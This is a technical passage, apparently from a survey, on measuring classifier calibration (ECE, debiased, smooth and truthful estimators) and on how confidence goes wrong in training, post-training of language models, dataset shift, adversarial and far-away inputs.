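A correction method can also score well because it directly adjusts the quantity being measured, as histogram binning does with ECE. On ImageNet, ordinary histogram binning cut ECE from 6.7 points to 1.5, a fall of 78 percent. The version of ECE that treats each predicted class separately fell only from 22.4 points to 18.1, or 19 percent. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that histogram binning has worked.

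ECE can rank methods differently from every other measure in a study. *JUCAL* (2026) compares ways of calibrating ensembles. One of them, "calibrate-then-pool", was second-best overall on the other measures but among the worst by ECE.

### Subtracting the noise

Debiased estimators subtract the expected noise from each bin. This is easiest with squared gaps, because the expected squared gap equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the bin's measured accuracy. Meteorologists worked out the correction, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning:

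debiased squared error = Σ (n_m / n) × [(acc_m − conf_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m) / (n_m − 1)]

In the earlier three-bin example, this lowers the squared error from 0.0032 to 0.0027, and its square root from 5.7 to 5.2 points. In the middle bin, which had 300 predictions and a gap of 3 points, noise accounts for three quarters of the squared gap.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to estimate calibration error well grows in proportion to the number of bins with the ordinary estimator, but only to its square root with the debiased one. They tested both on a CIFAR-10 classifier by drawing smaller samples 1,000 times from 7,000 held-out images and comparing the estimates with the calibration error on the full set. The debiased estimates were closer to the full-set value, especially with few cases or many bins.

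The correction does not fix cancellation. It can also return a negative squared error, and often does when a classifier is nearly calibrated. For ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues offer only an approximate version. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* proposes an alternative that chooses the number of bins from the data, on the principle that accuracy should rise with confidence. In its simulations, both methods had less bias than ordinary ECE. The debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models and the alternative on miscalibrated ones. Every binned estimator was more accurate with equal-mass bins.

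### Smoothing, and distance from calibration

Another approach replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences. This removes the sharp boundaries between bins, but the user must choose how wide a range to average over. The smooth ECE that Lane describes sets this width automatically. It smooths the differences between outcomes and confidences, using a width equal to the resulting error, so the measurement is finer for better calibrated classifiers. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds random noise to the logits before measuring the error, but the user must still choose the amount of noise.

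Posocco and Bonnefoy tested a smoothed estimator against several binned ones. They trained four types of model on synthetic data to obtain 540 sets of predictions, and computed the true calibration error of each set with 2,000 bins on two million cases. They then estimated that error from samples of 30 to 500 cases. For top-label calibration, the smoothed estimator was the most accurate at almost every sample size, although many of the estimators performed similarly above 300 cases. For class-wise calibration, no estimator was clearly the most accurate.

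*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that smooth ECE diagrams don't show how informative the predictions are, which makes it hard to compare correction methods that differ mainly in that respect.

Błasiok and colleagues instead define the distance from calibration as the average change in predictions needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. For the predictions 0.49 and 0.51, that classifier outputs 0.5 both times, so the distance is 0.01.

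This definition removes the jump, but the distance is hard to compute or estimate. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The number of cases needed to estimate it also grows with the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs. Błasiok and colleagues show that predictions and labels alone can at best give a quadratic approximation of the distance. Ignoring constants, a measured 0.01 could mean a true distance of 0.1, its square root.

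Several practical measures reach that limit, including the smooth calibration error, which is different from smooth ECE. Each difference between outcome and prediction is multiplied by a weight that changes gradually with the prediction, and the results are averaged. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any such set of weights can produce. The weights for 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so the error in that example is only 0.005.

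For people who have to use binned ECE, Błasiok and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting error. The sum is a loose upper bound on the distance. With 15 equal-width bins, the added width is 6.7 points, which is more than the whole error of many classifiers.

Either 0.01 or 0.49 could be the better description of the example. The classifier is only one percentage point away from being calibrated. But its outputs separate the two cases perfectly, and someone who acts only at a probability of 0.9 or higher would never act, even though every case at 0.51 is positive. ECE reflects this lost opportunity. It limits how much any user could gain by responding differently to the predictions, according to a proof cited in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025). *Testable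 and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that the smooth calibration error gives such a guarantee only through its square root. That paper constructs a measure that nearly combines the two advantages: a moderate sample is enough to estimate it, and a low value guarantees that decisions based on the predictions lose little.

### Tests and intervals

A simple test shows whether a measured ECE is higher than noise alone would produce. The test keeps the classifier's probabilities, draws a new outcome for each case as if those probabilities were true, and recomputes the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the distribution of scores that a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences would get. If the measured ECE is higher than 95 percent of those scores, noise is an unlikely explanation.

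A miscalibrated classifier can pass the test because the sample is too small. With enough data, almost any real classifier fails, including those whose calibration errors are too small to matter.

An interval for the size of the error would be more useful, but the ordinary bootstrap works badly near zero because resampling the cases adds noise to the noise already in the sample. For the perfectly calibrated classifier with 1,000 cases and 20 bins, the average ECE of the resampled sets is about 6.4 points, compared with 4.5 in the original samples and a true value of zero. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) reports that, on 1,000 simulated datasets, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true error 90 percent of the time did so far less often when the error was small. Two other general methods were reliable but produced wider intervals than the paper's own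 method, which is designed for squared calibration error.

Newer tests avoid bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) sorts the cases by prediction and compares neighbours. This test needs little computation and detected miscalibration at least as well as existing kernel-based tests. It works only for a single probability per case, so it suits top-label calibration but not the full list of class probabilities. Its accuracy guarantee requires that the calibration error doesn't rise and fall too much as the prediction changes.

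### Errors derived from proper scores

The previous section described how to estimate calibration error without bins, by measuring how much a correction lowers a proper score. At first, this method worked only for errors such as squared error, because the Brier score and the NLL do not correspond to absolute gaps. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to absolute gaps by letting the score depend on the prediction.

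For a two-class problem, the procedure fits a correction on four fifths of the test cases. For each case in the remaining fifth, it records whether the correction would raise or lower the classifier's probability. It then averages the difference between outcome and probability, counting each difference as positive if it lies in the direction of the correction and negative otherwise. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to a group of cases and is right on 88 percent of them, a good correction lowers the probability, and these cases contribute 0.07 on average. The procedure repeats these steps until each fifth has been held out once.

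The correction in V-ECE only has to have the right direction. A wrong direction lowers the estimate, so on average V-ECE never exceeds the true calibration error. V-ECE can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, with test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases. To know the true error, they fitted a separate model of how outcomes relate to predictions, treated it as the truth, and drew new labels from it. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated absolute calibration error in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for V-ECE and its variants.

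Ordinary ECE performed better in this comparison than its reputation suggests. With 15 equal-mass bins, it was statistically tied with the standard V-ECE on accuracy. Estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases were also better at ranking the models on each dataset. However, many of these classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true calibration error of 1.2 points, and results on tabular data may not apply to image networks.

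The difference was larger with three or more classes. Berta and colleagues tested five estimators of full multiclass calibration error on 168 classifiers, and V-ECE was the most accurate for all three types of error they measured. The one existing competitor, a kernel method, overestimated the error in 99 percent of trials. V-ECE underestimates it, typically recovering 72 percent of the absolute multiclass error but only 30 percent of the squared error.

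Proper scores also give an upper bound on the root-mean-square calibration error. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) proposes the square root of the Brier score, which is easy to estimate. The bound is close to the actual error only for very accurate classifiers. In the three-bin example, the bound is 41 points, while the measured error is 5.7.

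### Measures that misreporting cannot improve

A forecaster can sometimes appear better calibrated by stating probabilities he knows to be wrong. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities scores best, or nearly best, by stating them. It found that the existing measures it examined were far from truthful.

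Their example can be restated in terms of weather. In a three-day cycle, the first day has a 50 percent chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50, 0 and 100 percent. Over 100 cycles, the number of wet first days will typically differ from 50 by about four, which gives an ECE of about 1.3 points. A strategic forecaster also says 50 percent on the first day, then waits for the outcome. If it rained, he says 50 percent again on the second day, which is sure to be dry. If it didn't, he says 50 percent on the third day, which is sure to be wet. It therefore rains on exactly half the days for which he says 50 percent, so his ECE is zero, but his Brier score is twice the honest forecaster's.

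Haghtalab and colleagues propose computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the days. The forecaster can't know which past errors will count, and so gains little by trying to offset them. The new measure is truthful up to a constant factor.

A classifier evaluated on a fixed test set doesn't see earlier outcomes, but it can still score better by giving every case the same probability. Hartline and colleagues prove that for the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing all the predictions with their average never raises the measured error and often lowers it. This is because identical predictions have a lower noise floor. With 1,000 cases, calibrated predictions spread equally across 20 bins have a floor of about 4.5 points, while a classifier that gives every case 0.8 fills a single equal-width bin and has a floor of 1 point.

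Their own measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, works as follows.

1. Pick a random boundary between 0 and 1, and split the predictions into those below it and the rest.
2. In each part, add up the differences between predictions and outcomes, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of cases, and average over all possible boundaries.

This is truthful because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes equals the sum of their variances. Noise therefore adds the same expected amount to the score no matter how the cases are split between the two parts, so moving cases between them gains nothing. Ordinary squared ECE divides by the size of each bin, which breaks this property, but equal-mass bins with ties broken at random restore it. The proof requires independent outcomes, so it doesn't cover a test set with many scans of the same patient.

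The two-bin error is quick to compute, since it only requires sorting the predictions once. It is hard to interpret because it is squared, so it doesn't directly measure a gap in probability. A version with absolute values is not truthful, but it is within a factor of three of a computable form of the distance from calibration, and it gives 0.0098 for the predictions 0.49 and 0.51.

Truthful measures may also rank classifiers more consistently. In the experiments in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), changing the number of bins reversed the ranking under the ordinary top-label error, but the ranking stayed the same under truthful versions.

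### Why ECE is still worth reporting

ECE is easier to interpret than most of the alternatives, since an ECE of 5 points means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 points on average. It is also the score that most earlier papers report. In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, it performed about as well as the alternatives on two-class problems. Top-label calibration is a two-class problem because each prediction is either right or wrong.

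ECE's flaws also matter less when differences are large. Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the relationships between the families were largely the same under ECE, NLL and the Brier score. They recommend looking at ECE and accuracy together, because the type of ECE rarely changed which classifiers were unbeaten on both. On 10,000 cases, noise can't explain an ECE of 15 points, but it could easily explain the difference between an ECE of 1.5 points and one of 2.0, and many published improvements are about that size.

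### A recommended set of checks

The following checks need only the classifier's probabilities and the true labels of the test set.

1. Calculate the noise floor before looking at the results. If it is close to the difference that matters, collect more cases or use fewer bins.
2. Compute ECE with equal-mass bins, using several numbers of bins such as 10, 15 and 30, and add the debiased squared error. If the better classifier changes with the number of bins, treat the comparison as undecided.
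3. Simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities to see what a perfectly calibrated classifier would score.
4. Plot the reliability diagram with a histogram of the confidences, to catch the collapse into a narrow range that *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering, warns about.
5. Add accuracy, a proper score and, where needed, a class-wise error, as in the previous section.
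6. To compare two classifiers, test them on the same cases, resample those cases for both at once, and compute an interval for the difference. If their accuracies are similar, so are their noise floors, and most of the bias cancels.
7. If the size of the error itself matters, for example because a contract or regulation sets a limit, add V-ECE. A V-ECE clearly above the limit is good evidence of a violation, but one below it doesn't prove compliance, because the method tends to underestimate.

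## How classifier confidence goes wrong in training and in use

A classifier can become overconfident during training, and one that is well calibrated after training can lose its calibration when its inputs change. Several of these failures do not affect the expected calibration error (ECE) on an ordinary held-out set, so each needs its own test.

### Why the training loss favours overconfidence

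Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by making its logits larger. Suppose that a two-class network always gives its predicted class a logit that is higher than the other by the same margin m. Its confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), and if a share e of its predictions are wrong, its average loss is

NLL = log(1 + exp(−m)) + e × m

As the margin grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. On the training set the error rate e is zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. On new cases with an error rate of 5 percent, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94, where confidence equals the accuracy of 95 percent.

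| Margin | Confidence | Training NLL (all correct) | Test NLL (95% correct) | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.199 | 0.3 points |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.302 | 4.8 points |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.600 | 5.0 points |

Doubling the margin from 3 to 6 cuts the training loss by 95 percent but raises the test loss by half. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the logits doesn't change.

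*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that if a network is large enough to fit all its training data and training continues indefinitely, this process brings its test ECE toward its test error, which is 5 points in the table. The paper also reports that networks are often well calibrated on their training data throughout training, and that calibration error rises from training to test data by no more than the error rate does. A large gap between training and test accuracy is therefore a warning sign of poor calibration on test data, although the paper leaves the exact scope of the rule open.

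Guo and colleagues observed the process in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they lowered the learning rate after 250 passes through the data, test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. NLL then rose again while error continued to fall, from 29 to 27 percent. Anyone choosing the final network by accuracy alone would have picked a more overconfident one. Plotting NLL and error separately on held-out data shows when confidence is growing faster than accuracy, because NLL rises while error stays flat or falls.

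Simple classifiers can be overconfident too. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression, a linear classifier, is overconfident even when its assumptions are correct and examples far outnumber parameters. The overconfidence is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data roughly halves it.

Adding parameters doesn't always make calibration worse. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, using artificial data with known true probabilities. When they tuned the penalty on large weights for each network size, calibration followed a curve resembling double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. They also found that a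 Bayesian method that averages over many possible last layers was well calibrated but made more mistakes.

### Depth, width and newer architectures

In 2017 Guo and colleagues linked miscalibration to four features of the networks of the time. On CIFAR-100, ECE rose substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and adding more kept improving it well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown causes, but the pattern fits the loss formula, since bigger networks can fit every training example more easily and weight decay limits how large the logits become.

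The size of the effect depended on the data, as these ECE figures from their experiments show.

| Network | ECE on CIFAR-10 (points) | ECE on CIFAR-100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6 | 16.5 |

The old and new designs differ greatly only on CIFAR-100, which is the harder task. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* reports that the Wide ResNet had an average confidence of 87 percent and an accuracy of 72 percent on CIFAR-100, so overconfidence accounts for all of its calibration error. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a 152-layer ResNet had an error rate of only 2 percent, which left little room for overconfidence, and its ECE was 0.4 points.

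Minderer and colleagues tested a range of image classifiers in 2021 and found that the newer ones were among the best calibrated, although within most families the larger models were still slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones. But at the same accuracy, vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were better calibrated than ResNets of any size.

The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference to calibration. One ResNet had an ECE of about 1.8 points after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. As the loss formula predicts, longer pretraining lowered a larger ResNet's error rate from 23.2 to 17.6 percent but raised its ECE from 1.9 to 2.8 points.

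### Underconfident image classifiers

Some training techniques push confidence too low. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a smaller number and spreads the rest over the other classes. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.95, so the training loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94 and rises beyond it. That margin gives 95 percent confidence, which is right for the network in the first table. The same confidence would be too low for a network with 99 percent accuracy and too high for one with 90 percent accuracy.

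Minderer and colleagues trained the same image classifier with different amounts of label smoothing. The best amount depended on how badly they corrupted the test images. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. They concluded that smoothing lowers confidence without making it follow accuracy any better.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was 86.2 percent accurate with an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer was 81.8 percent accurate with an ECE of 3.8 points. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the pretraining or the regularization. Label smoothing is a plausible cause, since the one clearly underconfident family that Minderer and colleagues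 examined was also the only one trained with it.

An underconfident classifier is safer than an overconfident one, but it sends a person many cases it would have classified correctly. ECE doesn't distinguish the two, so the simplest test is to subtract accuracy from mean confidence and look at the sign.

The results changed when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on four medical datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were then both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. Calibration measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to the calibration of a medical classifier built from the same network, which has to be measured after fine-tuning, on the kind of images the classifier will be used for.

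### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A base language model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations and human judgements of its answers, a stage called post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures how post-training affects calibration. The study gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. It tested the fine-tuned versions with the same plain prompt as the base versions, and again in the chat format that most users see.

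| Model (parameters) | ECE, base | ECE, fine-tuned, plain prompt | ECE, fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

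Fine-tuning raised ECE by 13 points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Accuracy rose by about 5 points in total. Within each of the three families, the smaller model ended up worse calibrated.

The chat format matters partly because the models assign higher confidence to answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, without retraining.

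There are several explanations for why post-training worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that the reward models used in this stage, which stand in for human judges, tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model never loses points by guessing. The comparison of base and fine-tuned versions is good evidence that post-training worsens calibration, but it can't distinguish between these explanations. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model to recover better-calibrated confidence for its fine-tuned version.

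Models that take images as input and state their confidence in words have similar problems. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found an ECE above 0.25 in most settings for instruction-tuned models and for those trained to reason in text, nearly always because of overconfidence. Models trained to reason about images were better calibrated. Any of these systems should be tested in its final version, with the format that users see and the method of obtaining confidence that will be used in practice, because a good result for the base model does not show that the final version is well calibrated.

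### Corrupted images

Blur, noise and poor lighting usually lower accuracy faster than they lower confidence. This is partly because the softmax is nearly flat at large margins. If blur halves a margin of 6, confidence falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. If accuracy on the blurred images is 80 percent, the classifier is 15 points overconfident.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of methods under such conditions. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of distortion at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images gave a low ECE under mild distortion, but this rose sharply as the distortion increased.

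Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, were best calibrated under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the advantage of ensembles doesn't come from size alone.

Minderer and colleagues later found that calibration declined more slowly in vision transformers, and less in larger models than in smaller ones. The classifiers with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on several shifted versions of it. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on clean images didn't carry over to shifted ones, but they compared ways of improving the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different architectures.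 Both results can hold, because a good architecture can keep its advantage under shift even if a correction fitted on clean data doesn't.

In the study by Hekler and colleagues, the calibration of underconfident classifiers improved under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The newer networks improved because their accuracy fell towards a confidence that had been too low, not because they had become better at recognising hard images. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removes this benefit. At the two highest levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

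Testing for this failure requires no new labels, because a blurred picture of a cat is still labelled "cat". The test corrupts the held-out images at several intensities and plots accuracy and mean confidence against intensity. A single intensity can mislead, since an underconfident classifier may look perfectly calibrated at that level.

### New hospitals, scanners and cameras

Artificial corruptions only roughly approximate the changes in images that a classifier has to handle in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore collected eight tasks with real changes between training and test images.

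| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays | One US collection | Another collection, with different scanners, patients and disease frequency |
| Grading of diabetic eye disease | United States | France and India |
| Breast density in mammograms | One scanner model | Other scanners, and another image type from the same one |
| Tumours in tissue images | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals, with different staining |
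| Animals in wildlife photographs | Some camera locations | Other locations |
| Objects in 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings |
| Two tasks with 17 and 30 broad classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |

The study trained 420 models. Some started from random weights, in six architectures, and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. The study crossed five training losses with ten ways of correcting confidence after training, and measured ECE and the Brier score on familiar and shifted images.

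Their results on shifted images give the following order, from the best calibrated down.

1. Ensembles of three fine-tuned foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.
2. Single fine-tuned foundation models, with a correction fitted partly on unrelated images.
3. Single networks trained from scratch, either with that kind of correction or with a combination of two special training losses and no correction.
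4. Single networks trained from scratch, with an ordinary correction fitted only on familiar images.

The unrelated images in the second and third places were photographs of textures, one for every ten ordinary calibration images. Roschewitz and colleagues gave each a target that spreads probability equally over all classes, and they used these photographs even when the task was to read X-rays. The two special losses were label smoothing and entropy regularization, which penalizes confident outputs directly. The two losses together, without later correction, gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks with broad classes, their ECE was half that of cross-entropy training. Neither loss was as consistent alone. After correction, no training loss was reliably better than cross-entropy.

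Texture images and special losses both lower confidence in general, and part of their advantage may come from this, as with label smoothing. Their side effects are consistent with this explanation. On five tasks, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar images. In ensembles, where averaging already lowers confidence, adding texture images often made calibration worse. The evidence is stronger for fine-tuned foundation models and ensembles, because they improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images.

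The benefit of foundation models doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Minderer and colleagues that the amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. Even the smallest pretraining set in that study had 1.3 million images, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none at all. They also checked that the benefit came from pretraining and not from model size. Among networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

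Detecting this failure requires labelled cases from the new site. A sample of 400 is easily enough to reveal overconfidence of 10 points, because at an accuracy near 80 percent, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Each site or scanner needs its own sample, since overconfidence at one and underconfidence at another could cancel in a pooled sample.

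### Changed class frequencies

A classifier can lose its calibration when a disease becomes more or less common, even if every image looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier is trained on data in which half the patients are ill. It gives each patient either a 0.8 or a 0.2 probability of illness, and it is perfectly calibrated. It is then used in a clinic where only one patient in ten is ill.

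Of 1,000 patients there, 100 are ill, and the classifier gives 80 of them an 80 percent risk of illness. It gives the same risk to 180 of the 900 healthy patients, because it still misjudges one healthy patient in five. So of the 260 patients given an 80 percent risk, only 80, or 31 percent, are ill. Of the 740 given a 20 percent risk, fewer than 3 percent are ill.

Top-label ECE does not detect this. The classifier's confidence is 0.8 in every case, whether it predicts "ill" or "healthy", and it is right about 80 ill patients and 720 healthy ones, which is 80 percent of the total. Its top-label ECE is zero because the overconfident diagnoses of illness and the underconfident diagnoses of health fall in the same bin and cancel exactly. Its class-wise ECE is 25.6 points. Checking calibration after a change in class frequencies therefore requires a class-wise error or a separate reliability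 diagram for each predicted class.

A change in how often the classifier predicts each class is also an early warning, and detecting it requires no labels. The classifier flagged half of all patients at the old clinic but flags 26 percent at the new one. A change like this is a reason to collect labels, although a different scanner could cause it too.

If only the frequencies have changed, you can correct the odds of illness by multiplying them by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Here the stated odds are 4 to 1, the old prior odds 1 to 1 and the new ones 1 to 9, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent. In practice, other things tend to change at the same time. Four of the eight tasks in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues involve new class frequencies, always combined with another change, so their results can't show how much of the miscalibration the frequencies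 caused.

### Subgroups hidden by a good average

Suppose 5 percent of patients have a rare skin type, and the classifier is overconfident by 20 points for them but perfectly calibrated for everyone else. The group adds at most one point to the overall ECE. With 10,000 test cases, 20 bins and 80 percent accuracy, the noise floor is 1.4 points, so nobody would notice the group's overconfidence from the overall ECE.

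The group is easy to check once someone has recorded who belongs to it. It has 500 members in this test set, and the difference between their mean confidence and their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a 20-point difference is eleven times the standard error. ECE is less useful for this group because its noise floor would be 6.4 points with 20 bins. However, the simple difference misses groups for whom the classifier is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, so it is sensible to add a reliability diagram with a few wide bins.

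Checking calibration in many groups creates false alarms. If a classifier is calibrated for each of 20 groups, testing every group at the usual 5 percent level will still flag one of them on average. It helps to choose the groups in advance and to retest any flagged group on new cases.

Unrecorded groups are harder to find, but the grouping-loss estimator of Perez-Lebel and colleagues can reveal that they exist. Neither method helps with a group that is missing from the test set. The two tasks with broad classes in the 2025 study simulate this situation, because their shifted images show subtypes that were absent from the training data.

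### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one altered slightly to change the prediction. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured confidence on such inputs for four ordinary networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The alterations could change each pixel by up to 30 percent of its range for MNIST and 10 percent for the other datasets. Every network's average confidence on the altered images was at least 0.999, higher than on the original test images.

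This defeats any rule based on a confidence threshold. In Hein and colleagues' tests, a random genuine CIFAR-10 image had higher confidence than a random altered one only about 3 percent of the time. Raising the threshold would therefore discard genuine images before altered ones.

To test a classifier against attacks, the evaluator has to search for harmful changes to the image, because random noise rarely pushes it in the most harmful direction. The search usually follows the gradient of the network's output and keeps the change within a fixed limit. The evaluator must then report both accuracy and confidence on the changed images. These figures apply only to attacks within that limit.

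### Inputs far from the training data

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein and colleagues proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from the training data.

1. As long as the same units stay active, the network's logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a. The network thus divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.
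2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, beyond some α the input stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the margin of the top class k over another class j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j), where v_k is the row of V for class k. This grows in proportion to α.
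4. As the margins grow without limit, the confidence approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a trained network. Under that condition, the result holds for nearly every direction. Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect, because dividing the logits by 2 halves the margin and doubling α restores it.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow indefinitely, but image pixels have a fixed range. It also covers only piecewise linear networks, which excludes most transformers. However, the problem also occurs within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9 percent confident, typically by a factor of 8 for the CIFAR-10 network. They then clipped all pixel values to the valid range. More than 98 percent of the resulting images still had a confidence above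 95 percent.

To reduce the problem, Hein and colleagues added noise images to each training batch, searched near each one for the point where the network was most confident, and penalized the confidence there. The next table gives the average confidence of two CIFAR-10 networks. With ten classes, the lowest possible average is 0.10.

| Input | Ordinary training | Training with penalized noise |
|---|---|---|
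| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 images | 1.000 | 0.633 |

The new training solved the problem for noise and helped greatly with house numbers, without reducing accuracy. It did not help with CIFAR-100 images, which look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of objects. Such images probably matter more in practice, since a classifier is more likely to be given a picture of an animal it was not trained on than random noise.

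A simpler version of the method penalizes confidence on the noise images themselves, without the search. It also reduced confidence on noise to 0.100, but confidence was 0.985 on noise altered to raise it. Testing only on unaltered noise would therefore have been misleading.

Another remedy changes the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score outgrows all the others far from the training data, and proves that this prevents the original classes from reaching arbitrarily high confidence there. The guarantee applies only to distant inputs, so it doesn't resolve the problem of similar-looking images either.

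ECE is useless for inputs that belong to none of the classes, because no prediction for them can be right. Ovadia and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of confidence, and found that most of their digit classifiers were highly confident about images of letters. A more practical measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that would pass the confidence threshold for the system to act alone. With a threshold that accepts 95 percent of genuine test images, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network would also accept 78 percent of the house numbers. The evaluator should include unfamiliar images that resemble the genuine ones, and should not use any of the unfamiliar images to train the network or choose the threshold.

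## Cheap corrections that a new training method has to beat

Some corrections for miscalibration take only seconds and don't change the trained network. Others change the training loss, when training stops, or the number of networks. A new training method for improving calibration is worth the effort only if it does better than these.

### Temperature scaling

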